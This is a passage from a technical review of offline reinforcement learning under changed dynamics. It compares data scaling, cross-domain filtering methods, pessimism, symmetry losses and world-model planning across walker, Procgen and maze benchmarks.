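Many researchers prefer offline policies to stay close to the data, because value estimates for unfamiliar actions are unreliable and mistakes can be dangerous. Ni and colleagues accept that some caution may still be necessary, but argue that too much removes actions the policy may need later. Other researchers would leave adaptation to online training after deployment. Ni and colleagues consider this reasonable when new experience is plentiful, but less so when it is scarce or expensive, because a policy that has become too narrow may be slow to discover alternatives.

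Direct evidence for their proposal is limited. They cite earlier work in which adaptive policies outperformed static ones on simple problems similar to choosing between slot machines, and note that few benchmarks measure adaptation. They recommend testing a policy over several episodes in the same environment and letting it keep its history from one episode to the next. On walkers A and H, a policy that adapts should improve across episodes, while DrQ+BC would start each episode with the same weights and no memory of the previous one.

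## Does more data, or more varied data, reduce the drop?

For the walker, "more data" can mean longer recordings of bodies B, C, F and G, recordings of additional bodies, or a few recordings of the body the policy will control. If the drop on A and H comes from missing coverage, these should not help equally. Even a minute of recordings from H contains information about how H moves that another hour from B would lack.

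### More recordings of the same bodies

Lu and colleagues varied dataset size only on the standard walker and cheetah, where training and testing use the same dynamics. They trained each method on 100,000 and on 500,000 transitions of random, medium, medium-expert and expert data. The table shows scores averaged over the two robots and four kinds of data.

| Method | 100,000 transitions | 500,000 transitions | Reported gain |
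|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ+BC | 43.9 | 58.1 | 32.5% |
| Offline DV2 | 22.7 | 32.3 | 42.1% |
| BC | 44.8 | 49.7 | 10.8% |

With larger datasets, DrQ+BC gained most on expert data, rising from 34.5 to 75.3 on the cheetah and from 68.4 to 94.2 on the walker. Plain imitation (BC) had already scored 67.4 and 91.5 when trained on the smaller expert datasets, so much of DrQ+BC's gain was catching up to BC.

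Some of the gain may come from longer training. Lu and colleagues kept the number of passes through the data constant, so training on five times as much data also meant five times as many updates. In a separate test on one dataset per method, the benefit of extra data shrank beyond 200,000 transitions.

None of these results measure the drop on new bodies. In the dynamics experiment, DrQ+BC always trained on a million transitions. It scored 90.8 on the walker's training bodies, close to the 94.1 it reached with 500,000 medium-expert transitions from a single body. More data from the training bodies (B, C, F and G) could therefore add only a few points to that score. If it did so and left the scores on A and H unchanged, the gap would grow.

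### Six offline methods on new game levels

Mediratta and colleagues varied dataset size and the number of training environments separately, using the 16 games in Procgen. The levels of each game differ in layout, appearance and dynamics but share the same reward rule. The policy receives a small colour image and chooses from at most 15 actions. They trained on 200 levels, tuned the methods' settings on another 50, and tested on 100 new ones.

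The data came from policies trained online with PPO, a standard algorithm, for 25 million steps per game. The expert dataset holds a million transitions from the final policy. The mixed dataset, also a million transitions, combines data from the final policy and an earlier version that scored half as much.

They compared BC with five other methods. Three learn values: BCQ chooses only actions that are likely under the data, CQL lowers its value estimates for actions outside the data, and IQL avoids evaluating those actions. The other two use transformers, which take the history of the episode as input. BCT learns to imitate the actions in the data given that history, and the Decision Transformer (DT) also receives a target return.

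With expert data, BC had the highest average score of the six offline methods on both training and test levels, but PPO scored higher on both. The averages hide large differences between games, as these scores show.

| Game | BC, training | BC, test | CQL, training | CQL, test | DT, training | DT, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 12.36 | 7.85 | 6.98 | 2.21 | 11.42 | 1.47 |
| Maze | 9.00 | 4.46 | 7.34 | 3.04 | 8.74 | 3.88 |
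| Bossfight | 7.16 | 5.87 | 8.57 | 8.13 | 1.01 | 0.52 |
| Starpilot | 20.91 | 17.69 | 26.36 | 22.42 | 14.39 | 10.72 |

In Miner, DT learned the training levels almost as well as BC but lost 87% of its score on new ones. In Bossfight, CQL lost 5% and BC lost 18%.

BC also had the best average test score with mixed data, but all six methods had similar generalisation gaps on average, so BC's advantage came mainly from learning the training levels better. The same gap is a larger relative drop for a method with a lower training score. In Maze, BC fell from 7.80 to 4.77 and CQL from 3.77 to 1.97, so CQL lost fewer points but a larger share of its score (48% against 39%).

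Mediratta and colleagues also trained and tested the methods on a single level, to check that their implementations worked. With expert data, the offline methods did about as well as PPO in most games. With mixed data, the value-learning methods did as well as BC or better in most games. The value-learning methods fell behind BC only when they were trained on many levels at once.

### More levels or more transitions?

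Mediratta and colleagues raised the number of training levels from 200 to 100,000 in steps, keeping the dataset at 1 million transitions. Training scores hardly changed, but test scores rose and the gap between them narrowed for all six methods. When they kept 200 levels and raised the dataset from 1 million to 10 million expert transitions, training and test scores both rose slightly and the gap stayed about the same.

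The level experiment changed the expert as well as the variety of the data, because the researchers trained a new PPO expert for each number of levels, on that many levels. An expert trained on 100,000 levels may have learned more general behaviour than one trained on 200, and an offline policy that copies it would learn that behaviour too. The size experiment is not perfectly controlled either, because training on the larger datasets ran for a fixed three passes, while training on a million transitions continued until the score on the 50 tuning levels stopped improving.

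Still, the same pattern appears in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trained policies for teams of agents in RWARE, a simulated warehouse. More transitions from the same tasks improved performance on those tasks, but performance on new tasks levelled off. Adding tasks helped more. Increasing network size from 116,000 to 13 million parameters improved performance on both the original and new tasks, so a policy can also fail on new tasks because its network is too small.

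Mediratta and colleagues also tested policies on WebShop, a simulated online shop with more than a million real products, where a policy has to find and buy an item that matches a written instruction. They trained BC, BCQ and CQL on 398 human demonstrations. BC had the best average score on new instructions and the highest rate of complete success. With machine-generated demonstrations, performance rose considerably as their number grew to 500, then changed little up to 10,000. Each increase added new instructions as well as more data, so this test cannot separate the effect of variety from that of size. A new instruction changes the starting state and the reward but not the dynamics, so the results are weak evidence about changes in dynamics such as longer legs.

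### Denser coverage or a wider range?

Procgen is closer to the walker problem, but its test levels do not require extrapolation because the same generator produces the training and test levels. Layout and appearance change along with the dynamics, so a policy trained on 100,000 levels may do better because it recognises more backgrounds or has seen more arrangements of walls. The scores do not show how much it has learned about dynamics.

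For the walker, adding Procgen levels would correspond to adding leg lengths from the same range, such as using ten bodies between B and G instead of four. The cart example shows why this might not help on A and H. With data from b = 0.5 and b = 1.5, the best compromise for the policy u = −kx was k = 1. Adding data from b = 0.8, 1 and 1.2 doesn't change the best k, so the cart still diverges above b = 2.

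Adding b = 2.5 changes the best compromise to k = 2/3, which gives multipliers (1 − kb) of 0.67 at b = 0.5 and −0.67 at b = 2.5. The cart now diverges only above b = 3, but it performs worse at b = 0.5, where each step used to halve its distance from 0 and now leaves two thirds of it. A policy that could tell the carts apart could avoid this loss.

*Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that data pooled from several environments without labels are equivalent to data from a single "average" environment. More varied data may therefore not help a policy that cannot tell environments apart. Suppose half of the recorded carts have b = 0.5 and half have b = 1.5. A push of −1 from position 1 then leads to 0.5 half the time and to −0.5 the other half. A single cart that responds at random could produce the same records, so adding more of them would not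 reveal that there are two kinds of cart. The paper offers this as an explanation for the weak Procgen results. This explanation is probably less relevant to V-D4RL, where the image shows the length of the legs.

A direct test on V-D4RL would keep the total at a million transitions but take them from walkers A, B, G and H. If DrQ+BC then scored about 90 on A and H, its original score of 65.1 on them would be due to missing coverage rather than to those bodies being harder to control. A second dataset, with eight bodies between B and G, would show whether denser coverage helps outside that range. Nobody appears to have published either test.

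When a simulator is available, engineers often widen the range of training data by randomly varying the physics, a technique called domain randomisation, but it is hard to know in advance how wide the range should be. In *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025) use a small set of recordings from the real target to decide. They train several critics to agree on data from familiar physics and to disagree on data from a slightly wider range. If the critics disagree about the target recordings, the target probably lies outside the familiar range, so the method adds the wider data to training and widens the range again, repeating until the disagreement falls below a threshold. The policy never trains on the target recordings, which only determine when to stop. If disagreement stays high however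 wide the range becomes, the researchers conclude that they have varied the wrong physics or that the recordings are poor.

### A few recordings of the new dynamics

Lu and colleagues mention, but did not test, a situation in which data are plentiful for some bodies and scarce for others. Cross-domain (or off-dynamics) offline reinforcement learning studies this case. *Efficient Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics- and Value-Aligned Data Filtering* (2025) assumes a large source dataset and a much smaller target dataset. The source and target domains differ only in their transition rule, and the policy will run under the target dynamics. Training uses some target data, so this is no longer zero-shot and the scores are not comparable with DrQ+BC's on A and H. They do show what happens when the data include some of the missing coverage.

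*RIFT* (2026) explains why neither dataset is enough alone. The target data may cover too few situations to learn a good policy, while the source data cover many but often record the wrong next state for the target. For example, suppose a source cart has b = 1 and a target cart has b = 2.5. In the source data, a push of −1 from position 1 ends at 0, so a critic would value it highly. On the target cart, the same push ends at −1.5. But the two carts' next positions differ by 1.5 times the push, so source records of very gentle pushes are nearly correct for the target too. The task is to identify which source transitions are accurate enough to use.

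An early answer was to change the rewards. Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, let a policy practise in the source environment but penalise it for transitions that would be unlikely in the target. The correction to the reward is

Δr = log T_target(s′ | s, a) − log T_source(s′ | s, a)

The ratio of the two environments' transition probabilities can be estimated without a model of either environment, by training two classifiers to predict which environment a record came from. The first takes s, a and s′ as input, so its predictions reflect both the difference in dynamics and any difference in which states and actions each dataset contains. The second takes only s and a, so its predictions reflect only the difference in states and actions. Dividing the first classifier's odds by the second's gives the ratio.

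For example, suppose the first classifier gives a stride a 10% chance of coming from the target (odds of 1 to 9) and the second gives it 50% (even odds). The stride is then nine times less likely under the target dynamics than under the source dynamics, and Δr = log(1/9) ≈ −2.2. DARA applies the same correction to offline data. Xia, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ran DARA with a weight of 0.1, which would reduce this stride's reward by 0.22.

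Later methods mostly change which transitions the policy learns from. *Target-Aligned Bellman Backup for Cross-domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes methods that filter out unsuitable source transitions, such as IGDF and OTDF, from methods that generate new transitions, such as MOBODY, which learns a model of the target dynamics. *Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation via Selective Transition Correction* (2026) edits source transitions to fit the target instead of discarding them. *Generative Support Realignment for Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the narrow coverage of the target data as the central problem and generates target-like transitions for states that only the source data cover.

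### Sorting source data region by region

Xia and colleagues argue that many methods judge the mismatch for the whole dataset at once, although two environments may behave alike in some states and differently in others. Their method, LoDADA, works as follows:

1. It groups the target transitions into clusters (30 or 50 for the simulated robots) with similar next states.
2. It assigns each source transition to the nearest cluster and discards those that are far from all of them.
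3. Within each cluster, it trains a classifier to tell source from target using only the state and action. If the two robots reach similar postures by different routes, their dynamics probably differ there.
4. It ranks the clusters by this mismatch and keeps 90% of the source transitions in the best third, 80% in the middle third and 70% in the worst.
5. It trains a critic and a policy with IQL on the target data and the remaining source data, giving less weight to source transitions with a larger mismatch. A further term keeps the policy close to the actions in the target data.

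The classifier in step 3 could also react to a difference in behaviour. If one controller takes longer strides than the other, the states and actions differ even under identical dynamics. The method of Eysenbach and colleagues removes this effect with its second classifier, but LoDADA has no equivalent.

Xia and colleagues tested LoDADA on four simulated robots, using a million source transitions and 5,000 target transitions, all from half-trained controllers. In 32 tasks, the target environment had 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5 times the usual gravity or friction. In another 16, the target robot's limbs or torso were a different size. The policies used joint readings, not images. A score of 0 matches a random policy, and 100 matches an expert trained on the target itself. The table gives average scores per task, calculated from the published totals.

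| Method | Use of source data | Gravity and friction | Body shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | pools it with the target data | 28.0 | 22.9 |
| DARA | corrects the rewards | 27.7 | 23.9 |
| OTDF | filters individual transitions | 31.5 | 28.2 |
| DmC | filters, and generates target-like transitions | 32.7 | 24.5 |
| LoDADA | filters by region | 37.7 | 37.4 |

Correcting the rewards barely improved on simply pooling the data. LoDADA's total exceeded the next best method's by 15.5% for gravity and friction and by 32.7% for body shape.

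The tasks with new body shapes are the closest to V-D4RL, and their results vary widely. On Walker2d with greatly altered legs, LoDADA scored 59.0, compared with 20.5 for pooling the data. With a greatly altered torso, LoDADA scored only 7.8, compared with 4.8 for pooling. On HalfCheetah with a greatly altered torso, pooling did better, scoring 30.9 to LoDADA's 23.4.

Part of LoDADA's advantage comes from a term that keeps the policy close to the target actions, rather than from sorting the source data. In a test on eight of the gravity and friction tasks, removing this term lowered the total score from 316 to 289. Replacing the classifiers with a simple distance measure lowered it to 299, and pooling scored 275. All the methods in these comparisons had both datasets, so the results do not show how well a policy would do with only the 5,000 target transitions, or with no target data.

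### What kind of coverage is missing?

Xia and colleagues also gave LoDADA fewer or worse target recordings. The table shows three of their eight tasks.

| Task | 5,000 transitions, half-trained controller | 500 transitions, half-trained controller | 5,000 transitions, random movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, half the friction | 68.5 | 55.8 | 62.0 |
| HalfCheetah, five times the friction | 54.7 | 30.2 | 11.0 |
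| Ant, five times the gravity | 48.3 | 37.0 | 2.1 |

For the two large changes, 500 transitions of reasonable movement led to much better performance than 5,000 of random movement, even though the random transitions also followed the target physics. A robot that moves at random under heavy gravity probably spends little time in the postures of a working gait, so its recordings contain little about the dynamics there. The random recordings also give the policy poor actions to stay close to, which may explain part of the loss. With half the friction, the smallest of the three changes, random recordings led to better performance than the short set from the half-trained controller.

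Scores in most of the eight tasks fell as target data became scarcer, which supports the idea that missing coverage is one cause of poor performance under new dynamics. But data from the new dynamics is not enough if it covers the wrong states. For walker H, a short recording of even a clumsy walk would probably help more than a much longer recording of the robot thrashing on the floor.

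## Do value learning and pessimism cause the drop?

The evidence suggests that neither a critic nor pessimism is necessary for a drop of the size V-D4RL found, though both could still contribute. A critic trained on familiar bodies may assign higher values to the wrong torques on longer legs, and a policy trained to follow it would choose those torques. The cloning term could make this worse by keeping the policy close to torques that suited the old legs.

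The cart example shows how a critic can be wrong when the dynamics change. Suppose the critic has learned perfect values for b = 1. With the cart at position 1, it assigns a value of −1.0 to a push of −1 and about −1.6 to a push of −0.4, because the weaker push leaves the cart 0.6 short of its target. At b = 2.5 the correct order reverses. The weaker push is now ideal and has a value of −1.0, while the stronger one overshoots and has a value of about −2.5.

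*Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that only the ranking matters when a method picks the best of several candidate actions. Overestimating every action equally would do no harm. DrQ+BC is more sensitive to such an error because it divides the critic's influence by the average size of the critic's values. In the earlier example, with a mean |Q| of 50, the policy moved its torque 0.25 away from the recorded one. If the critic overestimated every value by 50, the weight λ would halve and the policy would move only 0.125.

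### A policy without a critic loses as much

BC has no critic, yet in V-D4RL it lost an average of 33% on the extreme bodies, compared with 34% for DrQ+BC. So a drop of this size can occur without value learning. Critic errors could still contribute to DrQ+BC's drop if BC lost a similar amount for other reasons.

That is possible, because BC has a weakness on the medium-expert data, where the half-trained and expert controllers pass through similar postures but apply different torques. If one applies 0.8 and the other −0.2, a policy trained on squared error learns to apply about 0.3, which may suit neither gait. Lu and colleagues attribute BC's poor scores on such data to this averaging. BC did better on a mixture of random and expert cheetah data, probably because the two behaviours rarely share postures. DrQ+BC has a critic that helps it favour the better torque, and its encoder learns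 from a different loss than BC's, so the two policies may produce quite different gaits even on familiar bodies.

The comparison is weaker evidence about the cloning term, because both methods copy recorded actions. A method with a critic and no copying would be a better control, but Fujimoto and Gu found that removing the cloning term usually ruins an offline policy. Zhang and colleagues tested online policies that did not copy a recorded controller, and these also lost performance on new bodies. A more direct test would vary α, the weight on the critic, and score each policy on A and H. If copying prevents the policy from adjusting, the drop should shrink as α rises. Lu and colleagues tried three values of α but did not report these scores.

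Pessimism is unlikely to explain DrQ+BC's drop because the method uses little of it. DrQ+BC pushes its value estimates down only by taking the lower of two critics' estimates. CQL is much more pessimistic, but Lu and colleagues left it out of the experiment with altered bodies because it needed separate tuning for each environment.

### Is the critic or the policy the weak point?

*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) asks what limits offline methods when the dynamics stay the same. A method may learn poor values, make poor use of good values, or produce a policy that generalises badly to the states it reaches at deployment.

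One study separated value learning from policy learning by using methods that finish training the critic before they train the policy, so each could be given a different amount of data. If the score rises with more critic data but not with more policy data, the critic is limiting performance. The study covered eight environments, including walkers, mazes and robot arms, with 15,488 training runs in total.

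They also compared three methods of policy extraction, the step that turns a critic's values into a policy:

- AWR copies recorded actions but gives more weight to those that the critic considers better than average.
- DDPG+BC maximises the critic's value with a cloning term, much as DrQ+BC does.
- SfBC draws several actions from a cloned policy and takes the one with the highest value.

The table shows average scores for some of the tasks, all with IQL as the value-learning method. The scales differ between tasks.

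| Task | AWR | DDPG+BC | SfBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running walker, exploratory data | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Running cheetah, exploratory data | 71 | 101 | 77 |
| Walker2d, half-trained controller | 73 | 81 | 68 |
| Four-legged robot in a large maze | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Robot arm controlled from images | 23 | 20 | 14 |

The three policies in each row learned from the same critics, so the differences between them come from the extraction method. DDPG+BC roughly matched or beat AWR in 15 of 16 combinations of task and value-learning method. The exception was IQL on the robot arm, the only task that used images. Changing the extraction method often mattered more than changing the value-learning method, though not in the large maze, where rewards are sparse and routes are long.

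Park and colleagues attribute AWR's weakness partly to its exponential weights. A transition with weight e¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with weight e², so a few transitions can dominate training. AWR also keeps its actions within the range of the recorded ones, while DDPG+BC can go beyond that range when the critic favors it. Too much copying can therefore keep a policy from benefiting from a good critic. In one maze task, DDPG+BC's performance depended mostly on the amount of policy data when the cloning term was strong, and on critic data when it was weak. An intermediate setting worked best.

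DrQ+BC already uses the kind of extraction that did best in most of these tests, so AWR's faults cannot explain its drop.

### Errors in the states a policy reaches

To study generalisation, Park and colleagues measured how far a policy's actions were from those of an expert policy π*:

error = E[ (π(s) − π*(s))² ]

They calculated this error for training states, for held-out states from the same recordings, and for the states that the policy reached when deployed. They then let policies trained offline continue learning online in six tasks. In many of these tasks, the deployment error fell while the other two stayed flat. The deployment error was also the best predictor of the return. Offline methods may already choose good actions in familiar states and lose most of their performance in unfamiliar ones. The measure is imperfect because it counts a good action as an error if the expert would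 have chosen a different one.

Park and colleagues also ran an experiment without a critic. They cloned two policies for the maze task, one from the robot's original coordinates and one from a reversible transformation of them, so both inputs contained the same information. Both policies had nearly the same error on training and held-out states, but one performed much better because its error was lower in the states it reached at deployment. Similarly, an encoder like DrQ+BC's could produce features that work well for walkers B, C, F and G but fail on H, and the problem would not show in the recorded data.

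None of these experiments changed the robot or its physics, so they don't test the other source of loss on longer legs, which is that the best torque for a familiar posture changes. The results make it plausible that unfamiliar states cause part of the V-D4RL drop, but they don't show how much.

One of the proposed remedies shows why the difference matters. On-the-fly policy extraction (OPEX) adjusts each action at deployment in the direction that the critic prefers:

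a ← a + β × (slope of Q at a)

This improved performance in many tasks, which suggests that the critics contained useful information that the policies did not capture. But OPEX would hurt performance on the cart with b = 2.5. Suppose the policy chooses the ideal push of −0.4. The value given by the critic trained at b = 1 is still highest at −1, and its slope at −0.4 is −0.99. With β = 0.1, OPEX would change the push to about −0.5 and make the cart overshoot.

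Value learning can still be the main limit in harder tasks. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested four standard methods with up to a billion training transitions and without complications such as images and unfamiliar goals. None of the methods solved all four tasks. The paper attributes much of this to errors in the critic's targets, which accumulate because each estimate depends on later ones. Using more recorded rewards in each target, and so relying on fewer successive estimates, helped considerably. The paper describes these findings as complementary to those of 2024, because its experiments had removed the earlier bottlenecks. *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise calls the generalisation of value estimates a fundamental bottleneck in tasks where a policy must reach a chosen goal.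 *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (2026) notes that extraction often decides the final performance, but that value learning still limits long and complex tasks.

The walker is easier for a critic because it earns reward at every step and repeats the same stride. DrQ+BC also scored high on the walker's training bodies, which would be hard to explain if its critic had failed there. Poor value estimates are more plausible on the cheetah, where it scored lower.

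### When does pessimism hurt?

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a form of pessimism that subtracts a penalty Γ from each value estimate:

pessimistic value = estimated reward + estimated future value − Γ(s, a)

The penalty is small for actions that are common in the data and large for rare ones. Suppose a common torque has an estimated value of 50 and a penalty of 2, while a rare torque has an estimated value of 55 and a penalty of 15. The penalized values are 48 and 40, so the method chooses the common torque, even though the rare one was better if the estimate of 55 was right. This is why some researchers recommend as little pessimism as possible.

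Weltevrede and colleagues argue that for new environments, the pattern of pessimism matters more than its amount. They studied a simulated arm with a shoulder and an elbow. The shoulder sits on a circle, and the arm has to bring its hand to the centre. The context is the shoulder's position on the circle. Rotating the whole arm changes its coordinates but not the torques it needs, so the task has rotational symmetry. They trained the policy at four shoulder positions, 90 degrees apart, and tested it at others.

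They first trained networks to copy given value estimates, which isolates the effect of pessimism from the rest of offline learning. Their first theorem covers pessimism that is the same at all four training positions. If the best correct action's value exceeds the best wrong action's by a large enough margin, a very wide network will very probably choose correct actions at every test angle, however low the values are. Their second theorem shows that in some problems, mild pessimism that differs between positions guarantees a failure at some test angle, while much stronger, symmetric pessimism guarantees success.

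The proof of the second theorem uses a simple example. An agent starts somewhere on a circle and has three actions. Action 1 ends the episode with a reward of 1, and actions 2 and 3 do nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, their true values are 1, 0.99 and 0.99 everywhere. Now lower some of the values by 0.1:

| Starting position | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
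| 90° | 1 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 180° | 1 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 270° | 1 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

Action 1 is still best in every row, and no value is too high. But the values of actions 2 and 3 follow a circular pattern as the position changes. A network that learns this pattern and continues it smoothly between the training positions overestimates action 3 at 45°, giving it a value of about 1.01. The agent therefore chooses action 3, stays where it is and chooses it again, so it never earns the reward.

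Both proofs rely on the doubtful assumption that a pessimistic value never has a larger magnitude than the true one. Lowering a value of 1 by 10, for example, gives −9, which has a larger magnitude. The margin required by the first theorem may therefore depend on the amount of pessimism after all.

The arm experiment does not rely on that step. The table shows average returns over 50 training runs; the best possible return is about 1.

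| Amount of pessimism | Symmetric, test angles | Asymmetric, test angles | Asymmetric, training angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.51 |

Symmetric pessimism improved the test return, probably because Weltevrede and colleagues lowered the value of every action except the best one, which increased the best action's lead and made it easier for the network to pick out. In real offline learning, pessimism can also lower the best action's value if the data lack that action, which is the usual reason for worrying about pessimism. The theorems exclude this case by assuming that the policy is already optimal in training, so they show only that strong pessimism can be harmless.

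### Teaching the policy a symmetry

With real recordings, pessimism is unlikely to be symmetric, because the data cover some situations better than others. Weltevrede and colleagues tested ways to correct this. They recorded ten episodes with the arm in only one position and used the fact that a 90-degree rotation does not change the correct torques.

The usual approach is to add rotated copies to the data and train as before. The alternative is a consistency loss, which penalises the policy for giving different outputs for an observation o and its rotated copy:

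total loss = ordinary policy loss + c × ‖π(o) − π(rotated o)‖²

The weight c sets the penalty's strength. The table shows IQL's returns at the test angles when these changes are applied only to the policy.

| Recorded behaviour | No rotations | Rotated copies | Consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Half expert, half noisy | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Noisy (60% random actions) | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.85 |

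Weltevrede and colleagues' explanation is that the consistency loss prioritises symmetry over accuracy. Ordinary training on rotated copies trains the network to fit the recorded actions at each angle, which it may do better at some angles than at others. The consistency loss directly penalises differences between angles, even where the output is wrong. Its advantage was less general with CQL. It scored 0.96 on expert data, compared with 0.89 for rotated copies, but both scored 0.60 on noisy data.

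Applying the rotations only to IQL's critic gave almost no benefit. The policy had learned from the critic only at the original angle, and it did not use the critic at deployment. In DrQ+BC, the policy uses an encoder trained through the critics' loss, so changing the critics' training could affect the policy more than it did here, where the critic and policy were separate networks.

These results apply to test contexts from the same distribution as the training contexts. Every test angle lies within 45 degrees of a training angle (or of a rotated copy), and the arm's mechanics never change. Neither condition holds for Walkers A and H.

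Knowing the right symmetry could help with new dynamics. For the cart, a push of −1 at b = 1 has the same effect as a push of −0.4 at b = 2.5. A designer who knew this could convert recordings of one cart into correct data for the other, and a policy that observed b could learn from both. Finding such a rule for the walker would be much harder, because longer legs change its inertia, reach and step timing all at once.

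### What can theory guarantee?

*Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* shows that unlabelled data from several environments look like data from one average environment, and gives an example of how this can harm performance. The example has two environments and three actions. In the pooled data, the upper and lower actions always earn 1, because the controller used each of them only in the environment where it works. The middle action always earns 0. A learner therefore chooses the upper or lower action, which earns an average of 0 across the two environments, although the middle action would earn 0.5.

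The paper suggests that BC may generalise better in such cases because it copies a teacher whose actions do not depend on the environment. That argument does not fit the paper's own example, where the teacher acts differently in each environment. A policy cloned from the pooled data would also choose the upper or lower action almost every time.

The proposed solution is to keep the environments separate and use pessimism within each one. The PERM algorithm makes a pessimistic estimate of each candidate policy's return in every training environment, then chooses the policy with the highest average estimate. A second algorithm, PPPO, needs no separate models. It updates a policy on one environment after another and returns one of the resulting policies at random.

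For PERM, the expected shortfall from the best single policy is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

7 √( 2 log(6N/δ) / n ) + 2 × (average total penalty Γ along the best policy's path)

Here n is the number of training environments and N measures the variety of candidate policies. The first term shrinks as n grows, but halving it takes four times as many environments. More recordings of the same environments reduce only the second term, and only if they cover what the best policy would do. Pessimism helps here because it prevents the algorithm from choosing a policy based on an unreliable estimate in one environment.

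The guarantee assumes that the training and test environments are independent draws from one distribution, so it does not cover a walker with legs longer than any in the data. It is also relative to the single policy that does best on average, which may be far from the best policy for a particular body. The paper reports no experiments, but its main idea would be easy to try on V-D4RL by training DrQ+BC with a separate pair of critics for each of B, C, F and G, since each recording comes from a known body.

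## Do methods that learn a world model lose less?

A world model helps under new dynamics only if its predictions stay accurate there or if it can correct them. Offline DV2's steady scores in V-D4RL don't show whether its world model helped, because its data and skill level also differed from DrQ+BC's. Offline DV2 also ran a fixed policy at deployment instead of planning.

### What a model can reuse

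A network that learns to predict the next state can learn from every transition, including those from clumsy or random behaviour. For example, a recording of a walker falling over is a bad example for a policy to copy, but it correctly shows what the applied torques do in that posture.

A program can also use the model to choose actions at deployment, a method called model predictive control. It predicts the outcomes of many action sequences, scores them, carries out the start of the best sequence and plans again from the new observation. It can select actions that no controller in the dataset took in that situation.

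But a model fitted to the old dynamics will mispredict the new ones. Suppose a planner learned its model on the cart with b = 1 and now controls the cart with b = 2.5. From position 1, it predicts that a push of −1 will bring the cart to 0, but the cart lands at −1.5. It then predicts that a push of 1.5 will bring the cart back to 0, but the cart lands at 2.25. The planner is choosing exactly the same pushes as the failing policy u = −x. It fails because it never uses the result of the first push to correct its estimate of b.

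A world model can predict familiar data accurately and still have such failures. In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) point out that some important dynamics, such as contact between objects, appear only under particular behaviour, which the recordings may lack. *stable-worldmodel-v1* (2026) tested DINO-WM, a planner that predicts features from a pretrained image network, on pushing a T-shaped block. DINO-WM succeeded 94% of the time when the goals came from expert demonstrations and 12% when they came from random behaviour. With unfamiliar colours or a resized target marker, it succeeded 10% to 20% of the time.

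### Planning through unseen mazes

*Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case for planning. It compares five model-free methods with PLDM, which learns to predict image features and plans with those predictions. All six learned to reach goals from recordings without rewards. GCBC imitates the recorded actions for a given goal, GCIQL and HIQL are versions of IQL, and CRL learns which goals are reachable from which states. The fifth, HILP, was also a baseline in the wind and friction tests of Bobrin and colleagues.

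In one environment, a point had to pass through a door between two rooms. The table shows success rates (%) with 3 million transitions of good data and with the same amount of data in which no recording passes through the door.

| Method | Good data | No recordings through the door |
|---|---|---|
| CRL | 89.3 | 14.7 |
| GCBC | 86.0 | 8.4 |
| GCIQL | 93.6 | 22.0 |
| HILP | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| HIQL | 96.4 | 26.3 |
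| PLDM | 79.6 | 34.4 |

With plentiful good data, every model-free method beat the planner, PLDM. Sobal and colleagues suggest that PLDM gains less from skilled recordings because it learns dynamics instead of a policy. When data were scarce, PLDM did better than the model-free methods, succeeding almost half the time with a few thousand transitions. HILP's perfect score in the second column shows that a model-free method can also combine fragments of experience.

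Planning was slow. An episode took PLDM 13.44 seconds and GCIQL 0.12 seconds, a ratio of about 112.

Sobal and colleagues tested generalisation using mazes on a 4-by-4 grid. The agent saw the maze from above, knew its own velocity and chose an acceleration. Each training set contained a million transitions of random movement, divided among 5, 10, 20 or 40 layouts. They tested the agents on 40 new layouts. They also tested the agents trained on five layouts in mazes that differed from the nearest training layout by more and more cells.

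PLDM generalised best, even with only five training layouts. The model-free methods mostly failed on new layouts, and their success fell further as the layouts differed more from the training ones. The paper plots these success rates but does not list the values. All six methods succeeded at least 97% of the time on a single fixed maze, so the model-free methods could learn a maze but could not transfer what they had learned to new layouts.

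A moved wall is a much easier change for a model to handle than longer legs. It alters the transition rule, because an acceleration that used to move the agent may now press it against a wall. But the walls are visible in the image, and the agent's physics stays the same. A model that has learned how the agent moves through open space and stops at walls can apply both rules in any layout. PLDM's maze predictor is well suited to this because its small image filters compute each prediction mostly from nearby features. A model-free policy instead has to learn which direction to go, and the right direction can reverse when a distant wall moves. Longer legs are harder for a model because they change how the whole body responds to a torque, so the old predictions may be slightly wrong in every posture.

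Even in mazes, planning can fail. In *AdaJEPA*, Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026) trained a similar planner on 25 layouts of a larger, 8-by-8 maze. On five unseen layouts, it succeeded 53.3% of the time with one planning algorithm and 49.3% with another.

### Training a policy inside the model

Methods such as Offline DV2 deploy a policy trained on imagined experience. They avoid the computation that planning requires, but they can't use planning to choose actions afresh during deployment.

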